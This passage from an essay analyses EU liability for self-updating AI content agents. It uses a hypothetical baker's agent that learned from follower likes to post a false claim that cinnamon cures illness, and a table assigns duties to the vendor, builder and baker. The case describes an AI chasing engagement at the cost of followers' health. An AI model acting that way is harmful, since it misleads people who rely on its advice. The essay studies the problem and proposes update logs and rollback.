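Regulators can order the deletion of a trained model as well as the data used to train it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos, along with photos it had kept after users deactivated their accounts. An operator who trains an agent on people's data without permission could have to delete the agent and pay a fine.

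### The cinnamon claim, party by party

The table shows how the four questions apply to the vendor, the builder and the baker under EU law, assuming the agent went on the market after 9 December 2026 and the builder hosts it.

| Party | New assessment after the change | Payment for the injury | Notices and labels | Use of followers' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Liable if the model itself was defective | None for supplying only the model | Needs a legal basis if it trains on the chats |
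| Builder | None, because the agent isn't high-risk | Strictly liable if the agent counts as a defective product | Must build in a notice that followers are talking to an AI | Needs its own legal basis if it pools comments from several customers |
| Baker | None, unless the baker gives the agent a high-risk purpose | Liable for negligence, or strictly after substantially modifying the agent | Must label public health posts that lack proper review | Needs a legal basis, and normally explicit consent for health details |

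A social network that only displays an agent's post isn't a deployer under the AI Act, though it has duties under other laws.

The builder is the party most at risk from the follower's claim. It chose to have the agent learn from likes and set no limit on medical subjects. A court could examine that design fault without knowing exactly when the agent learned the behavior. A contract in which the baker accepts all responsibility might let the builder recover from the baker what it pays the follower, but it couldn't stop the follower from claiming against the builder.

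The baker bears more of the responsibility if they knew about the problem. Suppose the builder's software had held back the first cinnamon post and the baker released it because such posts did well. The baker would have a poor defence against a negligence claim, and might also have broken consumer law. EU rules on unfair commercial practices prohibit traders from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, and another EU law restricts health claims in food advertising. If the baker sells cinnamon buns or a recipe book, these rules could apply however the claim arose. They may also be the quickest remedy, because an authority can enforce them before anyone is hurt.

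The vendor is the hardest to hold responsible. Its model may have produced the claim only because the agent's memory was full of popular posts about cinnamon. But if the vendor had replaced the model a week earlier, and the old one had always advised seeing a doctor, the new model might be part of the cause. The follower could show this only by running both models with the same memory, and by then the vendor may have withdrawn the old one.

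### Whether these rules are enough

Some lawyers think the EU already regulates AI too heavily. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it. On a similar view, content agents don't need rules of their own, because the follower can sue the builder, the baker is answerable for false advertising, and data protection law covers the comments. A duty to reassess an agent after every update would also fall on thousands of creators whose agents cause no serious harm.

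The rules on liability are the strongest part of this case. They make whoever still controls the software liable for harm caused by its learned behaviour, and that party is usually best able to test it. A builder that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to limit what its agents learn, even if no authority approves each update.

Liability applies only after harm occurs, and only to some kinds of harm. It also requires someone willing to sue and a defendant who can be identified. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so Shambaugh would have had trouble identifying a defendant. If a thousand followers each receive slightly bad diet advice, probably none of them will sue.

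The rules that apply before harm occurs mostly don't cover these agents. The AI Act's requirements on planned changes, feedback loops and monitoring after release would make sense for a system that learns from an audience, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Even if Raposo is right that high-risk systems such as hiring tools have too many duties, an agent with a million followers still has few beyond disclosing that it is an AI.

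The law also judges changes against a baseline that a learning agent may not have. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment, so it is unclear how to judge whether a later change is substantial. Researchers have proposed drift limits and update logs that would provide a baseline, but no EU rule requires them for an ordinary content agent.

A small extension of the existing rules would probably do more good than classifying such agents as high-risk. The rules could require builders that sell self-updating agents for public use to state what the agent may learn from its audience, keep a dated record of what it did learn, and provide a way to undo it. Builders would do most of the work, and each could do it once for all its customers. These requirements wouldn't prevent every false claim, but a follower's lawyer could find out, for example, when the agent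 began recommending cinnamon and whether anyone could have stopped it.
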